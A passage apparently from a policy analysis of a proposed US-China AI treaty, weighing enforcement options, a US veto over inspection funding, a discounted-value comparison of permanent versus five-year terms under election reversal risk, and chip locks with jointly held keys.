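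Helfer notes that international law lets a country suspend its treaty obligations after another party commits a serious violation, so China could lawfully suspend its own if the United States seriously violated the draft treaty. The draft would also permit cyberattacks or military strikes on American data centers as a last resort. China would have to weigh the danger of American AI against the danger of war with a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States could resist far more pressure than North Korea could.

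The successor could also stay in the treaty and quietly weaken it. The Executive Council adopts the budget and approves special inspections by consensus, so the United States could use its veto to deny the inspectors funding without triggering any of the penalties for leaving.

Before signing, China would have to value each promise without knowing who would win the election. The figures below come from the earlier model, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and a 40 percent risk of reversal at each inauguration. They assume that both versions bring China the same yearly benefit *b*, that the United States honors the notice period, and that nobody extends the five-year agreement.

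| Terms | Value if the promise runs its full course | Value with the risk of reversal | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, 12 months' notice | 20*b* | 5.9*b* | 71% |
| Five years, 4 months' notice | 4.5*b* | 3.2*b* | 28% |

The permanent promise is worth more than four times as much as the five-year one if the risk of an American reversal is ignored, but less than twice as much if it is included. The permanent agreement would also require China to restrict research and accept penalties for leaving, neither of which Finke's five-year version requires. A Chinese negotiator who expected a close American election would have good reason to prefer the shorter agreement.

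Jointly held keys could change the outcome under either set of terms, because China could respond to the American notice of withdrawal by refusing to renew approval for American chips. But the chips would already need to contain the locks, and if the treaty were only a year old, most American chips would have been made without them.
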